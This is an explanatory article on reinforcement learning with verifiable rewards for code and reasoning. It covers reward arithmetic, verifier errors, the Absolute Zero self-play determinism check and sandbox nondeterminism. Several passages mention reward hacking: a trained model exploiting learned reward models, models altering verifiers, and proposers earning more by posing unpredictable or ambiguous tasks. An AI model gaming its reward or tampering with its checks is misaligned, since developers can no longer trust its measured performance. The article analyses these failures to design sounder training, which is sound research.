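# Execution environments and unambiguous rewards in reinforcement learning on code and reasoning

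## How running a program becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic check. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and its parameters (billions of adjustable numbers) set the probability of every possible next token. RLVR changes the parameters to make text that passed the check more probable. The method suits tasks whose results a machine can test, such as a sum with a known answer, a puzzle with fixed rules, or a program that has to pass tests. In the older method, a second model trained on human judgements scored the outputs.

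### One task, from prompt to update

A small coding task might ask a model to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The training set stores the task with three tests that the model does not see. The list [3, 1, 2] must give 2, [10, 30, 20] must give 20, and [5, 9, 7, 1] must give 7. Three tests per task is realistic, as Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems with three tests each.

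The model receives the text and answers it several times, say eight. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The rollouts differ because the model draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so one attempt may sort the list while another loops through it.

A program then extracts the code from each rollout and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated execution environment. The execution environment is everything that can affect the result of a run: the language, its interpreter, the libraries, the limits on time and memory, and the files present at the start. Isolation protects the trainer's machines and stops the model from fetching an answer from outside. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a setup in which the model repairs bugs in real software inside a Docker container, a disposable copy of a system's files and programs, with the network switched off. In a single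 rollout, the model issues a command, reads the output and issues another until it submits. The software's own tests then determine the reward.

This process runs at a large scale. Each training step in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions. The sandbox in the *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) runs more than 1,000 programs at once, in 36 programming languages. *ScaleBox* (2026) identifies both the accuracy and the throughput of sandboxes as bottlenecks.

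The verifier is the program, or sometimes the model, that turns a rollout into a reward. In the example, it calls the function on each of the three lists and compares each result with the expected number. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Plesner and colleagues instead use the fraction of tests passed as the reward, and assign −0.25 to a response that contains no marked block of code.

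Suppose four of the eight programs pass every test. Of the other four, one has a syntax error, one never finishes and hits the time limit, one prints the number instead of returning it, and one returns the second-smallest number. All four get 0, because a binary reward doesn't measure how close a program is to being correct.

A reward of 1 also means little in isolation, since on an easy task every rollout gets one. The usual remedy is to compare each rollout with the others on the same task. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the group-relative advantage of rollout i is

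$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

where r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator, to avoid dividing by zero.) With four passes in eight, the mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A passing rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and a failing one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven where the calculation above divides by eight, and the values then come out at about ±0.94.

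The size of each advantage depends on the pass rate. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so the rare success affects the update much more than any single failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing.

Last comes the update. In its simplest form the training procedure moves the parameters θ in the direction

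$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives to rollout y_i on task x. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less so. *DeepSeek-R1* adds two brakes: a clip on how far a change in probability can count within one update, and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt contained a muddled paragraph of reasoning before the correct code, the update reinforces the muddle as well.

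### Where the method came from

In February, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the group-relative advantage as part of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), but its rewards still came from a learned reward model. In November, *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and replaced the reward model with a verification function. *Tulu 3* acknowledges earlier uses of the idea in mathematics. Its RLVR stage was small, with about 10,000 prompts according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* combined verifiable rewards with GRPO. Its developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen the model being trained exploit them during large-scale training.

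By October 2026, the method underpinned most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) calls group-based updates the dominant paradigm within the method. It is harder to establish how much the method contributed to the leading closed models, because their developers do not publish full training details.

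### False positives and false negatives

The arithmetic above uses only the verifier's output, not whether the programs are actually correct. The verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative).

If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the four correct programs in the earlier group, three rollouts have a reward of 1, the mean falls to 0.375, and the advantages become about +1.29 for those three and −0.77 for the rest. The rejected program's advantage drops from +1 to −0.77, so the update makes a correct answer less probable. If the verifier instead accepts one wrong program, that program's advantage is +0.77 instead of −1, and the advantages of the four correct programs also fall to +0.77.

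Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write the two error rates as conditional probabilities. With R* for the reward that an answer deserves and R̃ for the reward that it gets,

$$\rho_0 = P(\tilde R = 1 \mid R^* = 0), \qquad \rho_1 = P(\tilde R = 0 \mid R^* = 1)$$

so ρ₀ is the false positive rate, a share of the wrong answers, and ρ₁ is the false negative rate, a share of the correct ones. It is easy to misread these as shares of the rewards. Take a hard task on which 5 rollouts in 100 are correct, and a verifier that accepts all of those and 10% of the wrong ones. It pays out for 5 correct answers and, on average, 9.5 wrong ones. About two thirds of the rewards then go to wrong answers, although the false positive rate is only 10%.

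R* depends on what the designer decides to reward. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. Most verifiers check only the result, and the definition below does the same.

### What makes a reward unambiguous

Let x be the task as stated, y an answer, and C(x) the set of all answers that meet the stated task. A reward R is unambiguous when

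$$R(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \in C(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Only the task and the answer appear here. The load on the machine, the date, a random seed and the other rollouts have no place in the formula. (The advantage does depend on the other rollouts. The reward must not.)

C(x) can have many members. A Sudoku with several solutions still has an unambiguous reward if the verifier checks the completed grid against the rules, as *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) does in its suite of 400 generated puzzle and algorithm environments. Comparing the grid with one stored solution would reject all the others. Comparison works well when only one output is right, as in sorting a given list of numbers, so the verifier in *RLVE* runs a sorting program and compares its output with the model's answer. Execution can also supply the expected answer when the task is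 to predict what a given program returns, which is one of the task types in the Absolute Zero Reasoner.

For programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, C(x) contains those that behave correctly on every permitted input. This definition is an ideal, because, as Plesner and colleagues note, a finite set of tests does not establish that a program meets it. One way to get closer is to use a domain-specific language (DSL), which is designed for one kind of task and has fewer constructs than a general-purpose language. If a DSL's only operations move and recolour squares on a grid, its programs cannot read the clock, draw a random number or open a network connection, so far less can differ between runs.

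### Four places where the reward goes wrong

**The task text leaves the answer open.** The task of the second-largest number has this fault already.

```
Task: return the second-largest number in the list.
Test: [4, 4, 1] must give 4.
```

A program that sorts the list and takes the second number from the top returns 4, while one that first removes duplicates returns 1. Both pass the original three tests, and both are fair readings of the sentence. A new test that requires either number imposes a choice that the text doesn't state, and C(x) has no definite boundary until someone rewrites the task. There are few good figures on how often this happens. Cheng and colleagues discard every task on which a strong model fails all 16 attempts, because such tasks are often ambiguous or wrongly labelled, but this filter cannot distinguish ambiguous tasks from those that are wrongly labelled or just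 difficult.

**The reference solution or the expected output is wrong.** Here the text may be perfectly clear.

```
Task: return the second-largest number in the list.
Test: [5, 9, 7, 1] must give 5.
```

An error like this arises when someone generates the expected outputs by running a faulty reference solution, the answer supplied with the task and assumed to be correct. Here the reference returned the second-smallest number, so every correct program fails and a program with the same mistake passes. Even small, widely used collections contain such errors. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, are wrong. Cheng and colleagues remove tasks whose reference code fails its own tests, but that would not catch the error in this example, because the expected outputs came from the faulty reference itself.

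**The execution varies between runs.** The same program can get two different rewards.

```
First run:  1.9 seconds under a 2-second limit, reward 1.
Second run: 2.1 seconds on a busier machine, reward 0.
```

Software engineers call a test flaky when it passes on some runs and fails on others although the code has not changed. In training, the sandbox adds to this problem. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding agents, reports environment failures that made the reward independent of what the model did.

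**The final comparison can reject equivalent answers or accept wrong ones**, even when nothing is wrong with the task, the reference or the run.

```
Expected 0.5, answer 1/2: rejected, although the two are equal.
Tests use only three-number lists, program returns the second-smallest: accepted.
```

The program in the second line passes because the second-smallest and second-largest numbers in a list of three different numbers are the same. In the original task, only the four-number list, [5, 9, 7, 1], exposed the error. An incomplete test suite therefore produces false positives. Strict text matching produces false negatives, which can be very common. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, not the false negative rate ρ₁, which also depends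 on how many correct responses the checker accepted.

Gupta and Joshi use slightly different categories: wrong references, answer extraction, the checker itself, and any access that lets the model alter the verifier or its surroundings.

### Repeatable and still wrong

A deterministic program returns the same output whenever it runs on the same input. An unambiguous reward requires this, because if the same answer to the same task gets 1 today and 0 tomorrow, at least one of the two rewards is wrong. But determinism isn't enough to make a check reliable, since a check can return the same wrong verdict every time.

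Gupta and Joshi report an audit that found a mathematics verifier that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand would produce this pattern. Such a tolerance is harmless for measured quantities but wrong for counting problems, where 10,001 is a different answer from 10,000. Repeating the check any number of times would not reveal the error.

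Environments can be broken just as consistently. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) checked 14,601 task environments before training, retrying irregular infrastructure errors and recording repeatable failures as invalid. In TMax, the set of command-line tasks it used, 6.9% of the environments were invalid, and 5.9% failed the check of their starting state before any model had touched them.

Rerunning a program ten times would therefore probably expose the two-second limit, but not the other faults. The duplicate in [4, 4, 1], the reference that returns the second-smallest number and the rejected 1/2 would each produce the same verdict every time.

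## Tasks made from a program, its input and its output

The duplicate in [4, 4, 1] caused trouble because the task described a function in words that could be read two ways. A task can avoid this by showing the program and asking what it returns. Running the program then gives the correct answer. The Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) bases all its training tasks on this idea. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single language model write and solve the tasks, while a Python executor computed the answers and graded the attempts.

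Researchers call this arrangement self-play. The model acts as the proposer when its prompt asks for a new task, and as the solver when its prompt contains one. AZR's stock of tasks starts with one program that returns its input unchanged. Later prompts show the proposer six earlier tasks and ask for a different one, so training uses no human-written problems.

### Three questions about one program

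Each task is a triplet (p, i, o) of a program, an input and the output o = p(i). The proposer writes p and i, and the executor runs the program to obtain o. Take this program:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

With i = [4, 4, 1], the output is 1, because the program removes duplicates before it picks the second-largest number. Hiding the program, the input or the output turns the triplet into a question. AZR uses all three types of question, and each type needs its own check.

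In output prediction, which Zhao and colleagues call deduction, the solver sees p and i and has to state o. If p is deterministic, only one value is correct, so the verifier can compare the answer with the stored output. It compares them as Python values rather than text, so 1/2 matches a stored 0.5 and the order of a set's elements doesn't matter.

In input prediction (abduction), the solver sees p and o = 1 and has to find an input that produces that output. The stored input [4, 4, 1] works, but so do [9, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 6]. Comparing answers with the stored input would reject nearly all the correct ones, so the verifier runs p on the proposed input and compares the result with o.

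In program prediction (induction), the solver sees pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write the program that produced them. Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of pairs, including a chain of if-statements that returns the right output for every visible input and nonsense for everything else. To narrow the possibilities, the proposer adds a message about the program, and the solver sees only half of the pairs. Its program must also give the right outputs for the other half.

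The message is the weak part, since AZR puts no constraints on it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the program replaces each number from 0 to 4 with another (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, and so on) and adds up the results. The proposer's message gives only the function's input and output types (a list of integers and a single integer) and a request to find the rule. The five visible pairs happen to determine all five replacements, but only if the solver has already guessed the form of the rule. A program that fits the visible pairs differently gets 0, although it contradicts nothing in the task. The set of correct answers C(x) therefore has no clear boundary here, even though Python computed every expected output.

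### How a proposal becomes a valid task

A proposal for output or input prediction must pass three checks. First, the program must run on i without an error and return something, which becomes o. Second, it must not use any of fifteen banned modules and functions, including `subprocess`, `random`, `time` and `datetime`. Zhao and colleagues present the ban as a safety measure, but it also removes the most obvious sources of varying output.

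The third check is for determinism. AZR runs the program a few times on the proposed input and requires the results to agree, although no finite number of runs can prove that a program is deterministic. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues used two runs in all experiments.

Their published code for this check calls the function twice within one Python process and raises an error if the results differ. Both calls share whatever Python fixed when the process started, such as the seed that affects the order of strings in a set. A program that depends on this order can therefore pass and still return a different result in another process. The check also rejects a deterministic program that always returns NaN ("not a number"), because NaN is not equal to itself in Python.

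The check also covers only one input, which matters most for input prediction. Suppose a program behaves randomly whenever its input is negative, and the proposer supplies the input 5. Both runs give the same output, so the task enters the pool. If the solver answers −3, the verifier runs the program on −3, and the reward depends on chance. Program prediction may have a similar gap, because the text of *Absolute Zero* describes the full procedure for every new input, but the pseudocode lists only the check that the program runs.

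AZR raised the combined average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The final score was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The gain was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

Zhao and colleagues report no run without the determinism check, so their results don't show what it contributed. They did remove other components, using a 7-billion-parameter base model. Its average was 46.8 with the full method, 43.3 with output prediction alone, and 45.4 when they left the proposer untrained.

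### What repeated runs can detect

Suppose a program returns output k with probability p_k, and that its runs are independent. All j runs return output k with probability p_k to the power j, so the program survives the check with probability

$$P(\text{survives } j \text{ runs}) = \sum_k p_k^{\,j}$$

| Program | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.002 | about 0 |
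| Deviates 10% of the time | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.35 | about 0 |
| Deviates 1% of the time | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Catching the program in the last row with 95% probability requires 0.99^j to fall to 0.05, which takes j = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298 runs. For a smaller deviation probability ε, the number is roughly 3/ε, which soon becomes too many runs for a system that checks every proposal.

But rare deviations do less damage. If the program in the last row passes two runs, the chance that the stored output is the rare one is 0.0001/0.9802, or about 1 in 10,000, whereas the stored output of a coin-flip program that passes is always arbitrary. A few extra runs are therefore most useful against the worst programs. If 10% of proposals are coin-flip programs and the rest are sound, coin-flip programs make up 5.3% of the pool after two runs and 0.7% after five.

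All of this relies on the runs being independent. If the output depends on a setting that Python fixes when the process starts, every call within that process returns the same result, so repeating the call there can't detect that the output varies between processes.

### Why the proposer's reward favours unpredictable programs

Zhao and colleagues restrict AZR to deterministic programs to keep the verifier simple. Their reward for the proposer implies another reason. Let r̄ be the share of the solver's attempts at a task that succeed, which AZR estimates from eight attempts. The proposer then receives

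$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is zero for tasks that the solver always or never solves, and otherwise higher for harder tasks. The following is derived from this formula and is not a result that Zhao and colleagues report.

Take a program that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and suppose that there is no determinism check. The executor runs the program once and stores the result, which the solver has no way to know. Say that the solver answers 1 with probability q. If the stored value is 1, the proposer's expected reward is 1 − q, less a correction of (1 − q)⁸ for the case in which all eight attempts fail. The case of a stored 0 is the mirror image, and the average of the two is

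$$\frac{1 - q^8 - (1-q)^8}{2}$$

For q = 0.5 this gives 0.496. A sound task that the solver gets right 90% of the time earns only 0.1.

Coin flips don't beat every alternative. A sound task with a success rate of one half earns the same, and one with a success rate of one in eight earns 0.875. The difference is that the solver can learn a sound task, and its reward then shrinks, whereas no amount of training helps it to predict a coin. (The coin's reward does shrink if the solver settles on one answer. It is 0.285 at q = 0.9 and zero at q = 1, because all eight attempts then succeed or fail together.)

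The effect on training depends on the other proposals, because AZR compares each proposal with the rest of its batch of 64 for the same type of task. If 63 sound tasks earned 0.1 each and one coin-flip task earned 0.5, the coin-flip task's advantage would be about +7.9, and the update would strongly favour similar programs.

With two runs, the check catches only half of the coin flips, but this may be enough because a proposal that fails validation counts as a formatting error and earns −1. A coin flip therefore earns −1 half of the time and about 0.5 otherwise, for an average of about −0.25. The deterrent comes mostly from the penalty, since if rejected proposals earned 0 instead, a coin flip would average about +0.25, still more than the easy sound task earns.

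Repeated runs can't filter out programs that are deterministic but too hard to predict. A program might multiply large numbers thousands of times and return whether some digit in the middle is odd. If the solver can't carry out the arithmetic, the answer is another coin flip, and the proposer earns the same reward for it. The banned list includes `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which would make such programs very short to write. The stored answer is still correct, so the solver's reward stays unambiguous, and the main harm is wasted training.

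### Experiments without the check

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by self-play on output prediction, with and without a gate that admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate, and with execution grading the answers, accuracy on validation tasks of the same kind rose from about 0.14 to 0.71. Without the gate, accuracy fell to 0.002, and the pool filled with programs whose output depended on hash order, the display of floating-point numbers or side effects.

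The derivation predicts this result, but there are other possible explanations. Without the gate, every response that the system can parse enters the pool, including programs that crash, so the experiment removes the execution check and the determinism check together. The proposer's reward also differs from AZR's. It is 1 − r̄ with no exception for tasks that the solver never solves, so the proposer receives the full reward of 1 for a program whose output the solver can't predict. Every configuration also trained the proposer, so it is hard to tell whether the reward led it to write these programs or whether it would have written them anyway.

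Pu and colleagues also repeated the training in a small language with 15 operators on integers. Programs in this language can fail, for instance by dividing by zero, but their output can't vary between runs. Without the gate, solvers graded by execution did not collapse in this language. Their accuracy was 0.50 in one configuration and 0.58 in another, compared with 0.53 before training and 0.61 with the gate. This suggests that varying output harmed training in Python more than crashing programs did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model had already been trained on a lot of Python but not on the small language.

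A different reward could make the problem worse. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which builds on AZR's code, examines whether the model improves when the proposer aims at easier tasks. If a new reward peaked at a success rate of one half, a coin flip would be close to the ideal task, and the system would depend even more on its determinism check.

### Agreement in place of execution

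Many questions, such as algebra word problems, come without a program to run. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give the proposer a topic to write questions about, and treat the majority answer among the solver's four attempts at each question as correct. An attempt that matches the majority gets a reward of 1. The proposer gets 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree, and 0 otherwise.

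Self-play of this kind raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations (best scores during training, averaged over three runs). Some of the gain came from learning to format answers properly. When Chen and colleagues rewarded only the format, the model reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on linear equations, so formatting accounts for most of the improvement on the latter.

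A majority vote can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct answer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk that training reinforces such mistakes. In one of their printed samples, the solver calculates 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, drops the fraction after the division and answers 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts did the same, 235 would become the rewarded answer. In *Tempo-Zero*, Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026) show a vote that did go wrong, on a question about a shell game. Two of the eight answers were right, but the majority chose a wrong one.

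The incentive to propose bad questions is also stronger without an executor. The proposer earns a reward of 1 unless all four of the solver's attempts give the same answer. By the same kind of derivation as before, a question that splits the solver evenly between two answers earns 0.875 on average, because all four attempts agree one time in eight. If the solver gives one answer 90% of the time, the average is only 0.34. An ambiguous question therefore earns a higher average reward than a clear one, and there is no program execution to reveal the ambiguity.

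For programming tasks, Chen and colleagues run the solver's code on five tests, but the proposer writes the tests, including the expected outputs. The proposer gets a reward of 1 if the code passes some tests and fails others. If a problem is so easy that the solver always gets it right, the proposer gets 0 when all five tests are correct but 1 when one expected output is wrong, because every correct program then passes four of the five. AZR avoids this fault by running the program to get the expected outputs. Despite the fault, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' solver on problems from the contest site Codeforces rose from 32.0% to 39.1%.

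Rewarding agreement among a solver's answers works much better when an executor has selected the tasks. In some of their runs, Pu and colleagues rewarded each answer by the share of 16 attempts that gave the same one. With the gate on, these solvers reached an accuracy of 0.67 in Python, compared with 0.71 for the solver graded by execution. With the gate off, they earned nearly the full reward within about 200 steps, while nearly all their answers were wrong. Without a gate, accuracy also fell in the small deterministic language, to 0.38 and 0.18, so a deterministic language doesn't prevent this failure if the solver's reward doesn't depend on the executor's result.

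Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate has to be by letting through a fixed share of the programs it would have rejected, again with agreement as the reward. Accuracy was 0.674 when they admitted none, 0.651 at 20% and 0.004 at 40%. In another run they admitted 5% after 150 steps with the strict gate, and accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, against 0.686 with the strict gate throughout. This is odd, because admitting 5% from the start had left accuracy at 0.668. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the gap, so the exact threshold deserves little weight.

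### Other executors, and programs that stay random

Zhao and colleagues consider programs with random output a promising extension. Several successors from 2026 instead changed the executor or the kind of task. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan, and an optimisation program solves it. The proposer gets no reward unless the problem is feasible and bounded and the program finds the optimum, so every accepted problem has a definite best value. The rest of the reward depends on whether the proposer's own code reproduces that value and on how informative the problem's structure is. The reward doesn't depend on the solver's failures, so the proposer gains nothing by posing coin flips. It also did better than a baseline that used the solver's success rate.

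Other systems keep self-play but alter what counts as a valid or useful task:

- *Explorer-Zero* (2026) covers long tasks with many steps. It discards any task whose completion nothing can verify, and the proposer gets zero for it.
- *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the usual reward of 1 − r̄ with one based on how training on the task would move the solver.
- *Improving LLM Code Reasoning via Semantic Equivalence Self-Play with Formal Verification* (2026) has the proposer prove that two programs are equivalent.

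Zhu and colleagues do allow randomness, but they control it. Their programs render videos, and the record of each execution provides the correct answers about what happened and when. Parameters stored with each video fix all the random choices, so the same parameters always give the same result. AZR could do the same by making the random seed part of the input i, although a solver would then have to work out the generator's random numbers by hand to predict the output.

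A program whose output stays random needs a different question, such as how probable each output is. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a training method in which the model states its confidence along with its answer, and a proper scoring rule determines part of the reward. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives the best expected score to an honest probability. Squared error is a standard example. If a program returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, a solver that states the probability q has an expected squared error of

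$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest at q = p. For a coin flip the best answer is therefore 0.5, and the solver can learn to give it.

With a single run, the reward would still depend on how the coin landed. The executor could reduce this dependence by running the program many times and comparing q with the observed frequency. AZR's check uses two runs, but a fair coin would need about 400 for the observed frequency to fall within 0.05 of the true probability 95% of the time.

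## Why the same code can give different results in a general-purpose sandbox

AZR's determinism check calls a program twice in one process. A grader may run the same program hours later, in a new process and on a different machine, when conditions outside the code and its input may have changed. A Python program can ask the operating system for the time, a random number, a list of files or a web page, and it needs memory and processor time to run. The same dependencies make tests flaky in ordinary software. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that traced flaky tests and builds to the network, computing resources and the way package managers choose versions.

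### Random numbers, hash order and the clock

A random number generator computes its numbers from a starting value, the seed, which Python takes from the operating system unless the program supplies one. Calling `random.seed(0)` first produces the same sequence on every run, but only for Python's `random` module. The numerical library NumPy has its own generator, and functions such as `uuid.uuid4`, which makes unique identifiers, read randomness directly from the operating system. To control all of them, a sandbox has to replace the operating system's source of randomness.

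The order of a set is harder to spot, because nothing in the code mentions chance:

```
def first(words):
    return list(set(words))[0]
```

With the input ["pear", "fig", "plum"], this function can return a different word each time Python starts. Python places each string in the set according to its hash, a number computed from the string. Python also mixes a random value into the computation at start-up, so that attackers can't prepare strings whose hashes collide. Small integers hash to themselves, so a set of them keeps the same order between runs. Setting the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED` to 0 before Python starts removes the variation for strings, and sorting the set makes its original order irrelevant. The variable doesn't help with objects that Python hashes by their memory address, which can also change between runs. File listings can vary too, because Linux doesn't guarantee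 the order in which it returns a directory's files.

A test that reads the clock can pass for months and then fail, for example because a certificate in the test data has expired. Results can also depend on the time zone, since Unix timestamp 0 is 1 a.m. on 1 January 1970 in Berlin but 7 p.m. on 31 December 1969 in New York. Setting every sandbox to UTC removes time zone differences, but the expired certificate requires a simulated clock that starts from a chosen date. This clock must keep advancing, or a program that waits for one second to pass would wait forever.

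### The network and package versions

A test that downloads a page depends on the page still being there, and an installation command without a version number fetches whatever version is newest that day. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox service that Amazon built for training coding agents. The paper uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in Python projects, each with a reference patch (the change that fixed the bug). Across several execution conditions, 15 of the 500 reference patches received different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. A grader that blocks the network would therefore reject some of the official solutions.

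Leaving the network open also causes problems. Results then depend on other people's servers, and the model can look up a published solution instead of solving the task.

### Threads and floating-point arithmetic

Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time and share its memory. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 7. If one finishes before the other starts, the counter ends at 9. If both read the 7 before either writes, both write 8 and the counter ends at 8. The operating system decides when each thread runs, based partly on what else the machine is doing.

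A lock, which lets only one thread use the counter at a time, would fix the program. But the sandbox has to run the code as the model wrote it, so it must either accept the variation or control the order in which threads run. Restricting the program to one processor core doesn't fully control that order, because the operating system still switches between threads at times that vary between runs.

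Floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most fractions, have limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If several threads or a graphics processor compute a sum in parallel, the last digits can vary from run to run. Results can also vary when libraries tune performance by choosing among several versions of an operation. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) recommends settings that force a deterministic version.

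Differences between machines are harder to remove. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots and found that results from two builds of the physics simulator MuJoCo differed in the last binary digit at the first step, so the same seed no longer reproduced the same training run. Using one build, one type of processor and a fixed number of threads helps. Where this isn't practical, the grader has to tolerate small differences.

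### Leftover state and memory limits

When a sandbox grades several rollouts in a row, one rollout can leave something behind for the next, such as a file, an upgraded package or a running process. The version-control commands `git reset` and `git clean` restore a project's own files but not the rest of the system. Before reusing a grading sandbox, Yan and colleagues' service compares it with a record of its initial state, including the installed packages, home directories, environment variables and running processes. The service then either restores that state or deletes the sandbox.

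How often a sandbox must be replaced depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, only 8 of 64,199 checks led to a new sandbox, but on SWE-Gym, another collection of software tasks, 23.7% did, mostly because the tests rebuilt parts of the project. Yan and colleagues also tested the reused sandboxes by grading 3,646 patches a second time, and 3,642 got the same verdict. Three of the four disagreements came from one sandbox with an unexplained fault in its testing tool, and the fourth came from a flaky test.

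Creating a new sandbox for each grading run avoids the problem but takes time. On SWE-Gym, it took a median of 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the necessary files and 17.4 seconds when it had to download them.

Memory is a less predictable constraint. Linux kills a process when its container exceeds the memory limit. Peak use can vary between runs of the same code because it depends on how many processes are using a lot of memory at the same time. A more tolerant sandbox reserves the amount of memory each task is expected to need and sets the kill limit well above it.

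### A correct program that times out

Time limits cause a similar problem. Take a correct program that needs 1.2 seconds of processor time and has a wall-clock limit of 2 seconds. Wall-clock time includes the time that a program spends waiting for its turn on the processor. If c is the processor time that a program needs and s is the share of a core that it gets, it finishes after about

$$T = \frac{c}{s}$$

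seconds. With a limit of L seconds, it passes only if s is at least c/L, here 1.2/2 = 0.6 of a core.

Suppose all eight rollouts of a task contain correct programs with this running time, and the sandbox machine has four cores. The first four programs start on an idle machine, so each gets its own core and finishes in 1.2 seconds. When the other four start, eight programs from other tasks are also running. The twelve programs share four cores, so each gets a third of a core and would need 3.6 seconds. The sandbox kills this task's four programs after 2 seconds, when each has done about 0.67 seconds of work.

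Without the delay, all eight rollouts would have earned 1 and the task would have had no effect on the model. Instead, four of the correct programs get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, so the update favours the answers that happened to run first. Uneven load is worse here than a load that slows all eight equally, because then all eight would have failed and the task would again have had no effect.

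Slower correct programs are more likely to fail wrongly in a busy sandbox. With a two-second time limit, a program that needs 0.2 seconds of CPU time passes unless its share drops below a tenth of a core, but one that needs 1.8 seconds fails as soon as its share drops below 0.9 of a core. Over many tasks, a busy sandbox therefore rewards programs for running faster than the tasks require.

A limit on processor time would treat both batches nearly alike, because waiting doesn't count. Processor time still varies somewhat when programs compete for the processor's fast memory. A program that sleeps uses almost no processor time, so the sandbox also needs a generous wall-clock limit. With a 10-second wall-clock limit, the program above would finish on an eighth of a core, but every infinite loop that only sleeps would occupy a slot for 10 seconds. Some small languages count execution steps instead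 of time.

### What a container fixes

Most of these systems run code in containers. Each container starts from an image, a stored copy of the files, libraries and interpreter, so all containers from one image begin with the same versions. The trainer has to identify the image by its digest, a hash of its contents, because a name such as `python:3.12` may later refer to a newer image. The image can also set the hash seed and the time zone.

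A container shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with other containers on the machine, reads the same clock and competes for the same processors and disks. Its image doesn't determine how much memory or network access it gets. Yan and colleagues therefore run a short probe before each grading to compare the actual network access, processor allowance, memory limit, time limit, hash seed and time zone with the values the task declares.

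In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) offer indirect evidence that timing depends on more than the task's files. They trained three models on software tasks, once in ordinary containers and once in a lighter sandbox that isolates each task's files without a container image. Both setups could use 32 processor cores. Commands exceeded the 60-second limit an average of 0.83 to 0.93 times per rollout in the containers and 0.31 to 0.39 times in the lighter sandbox.

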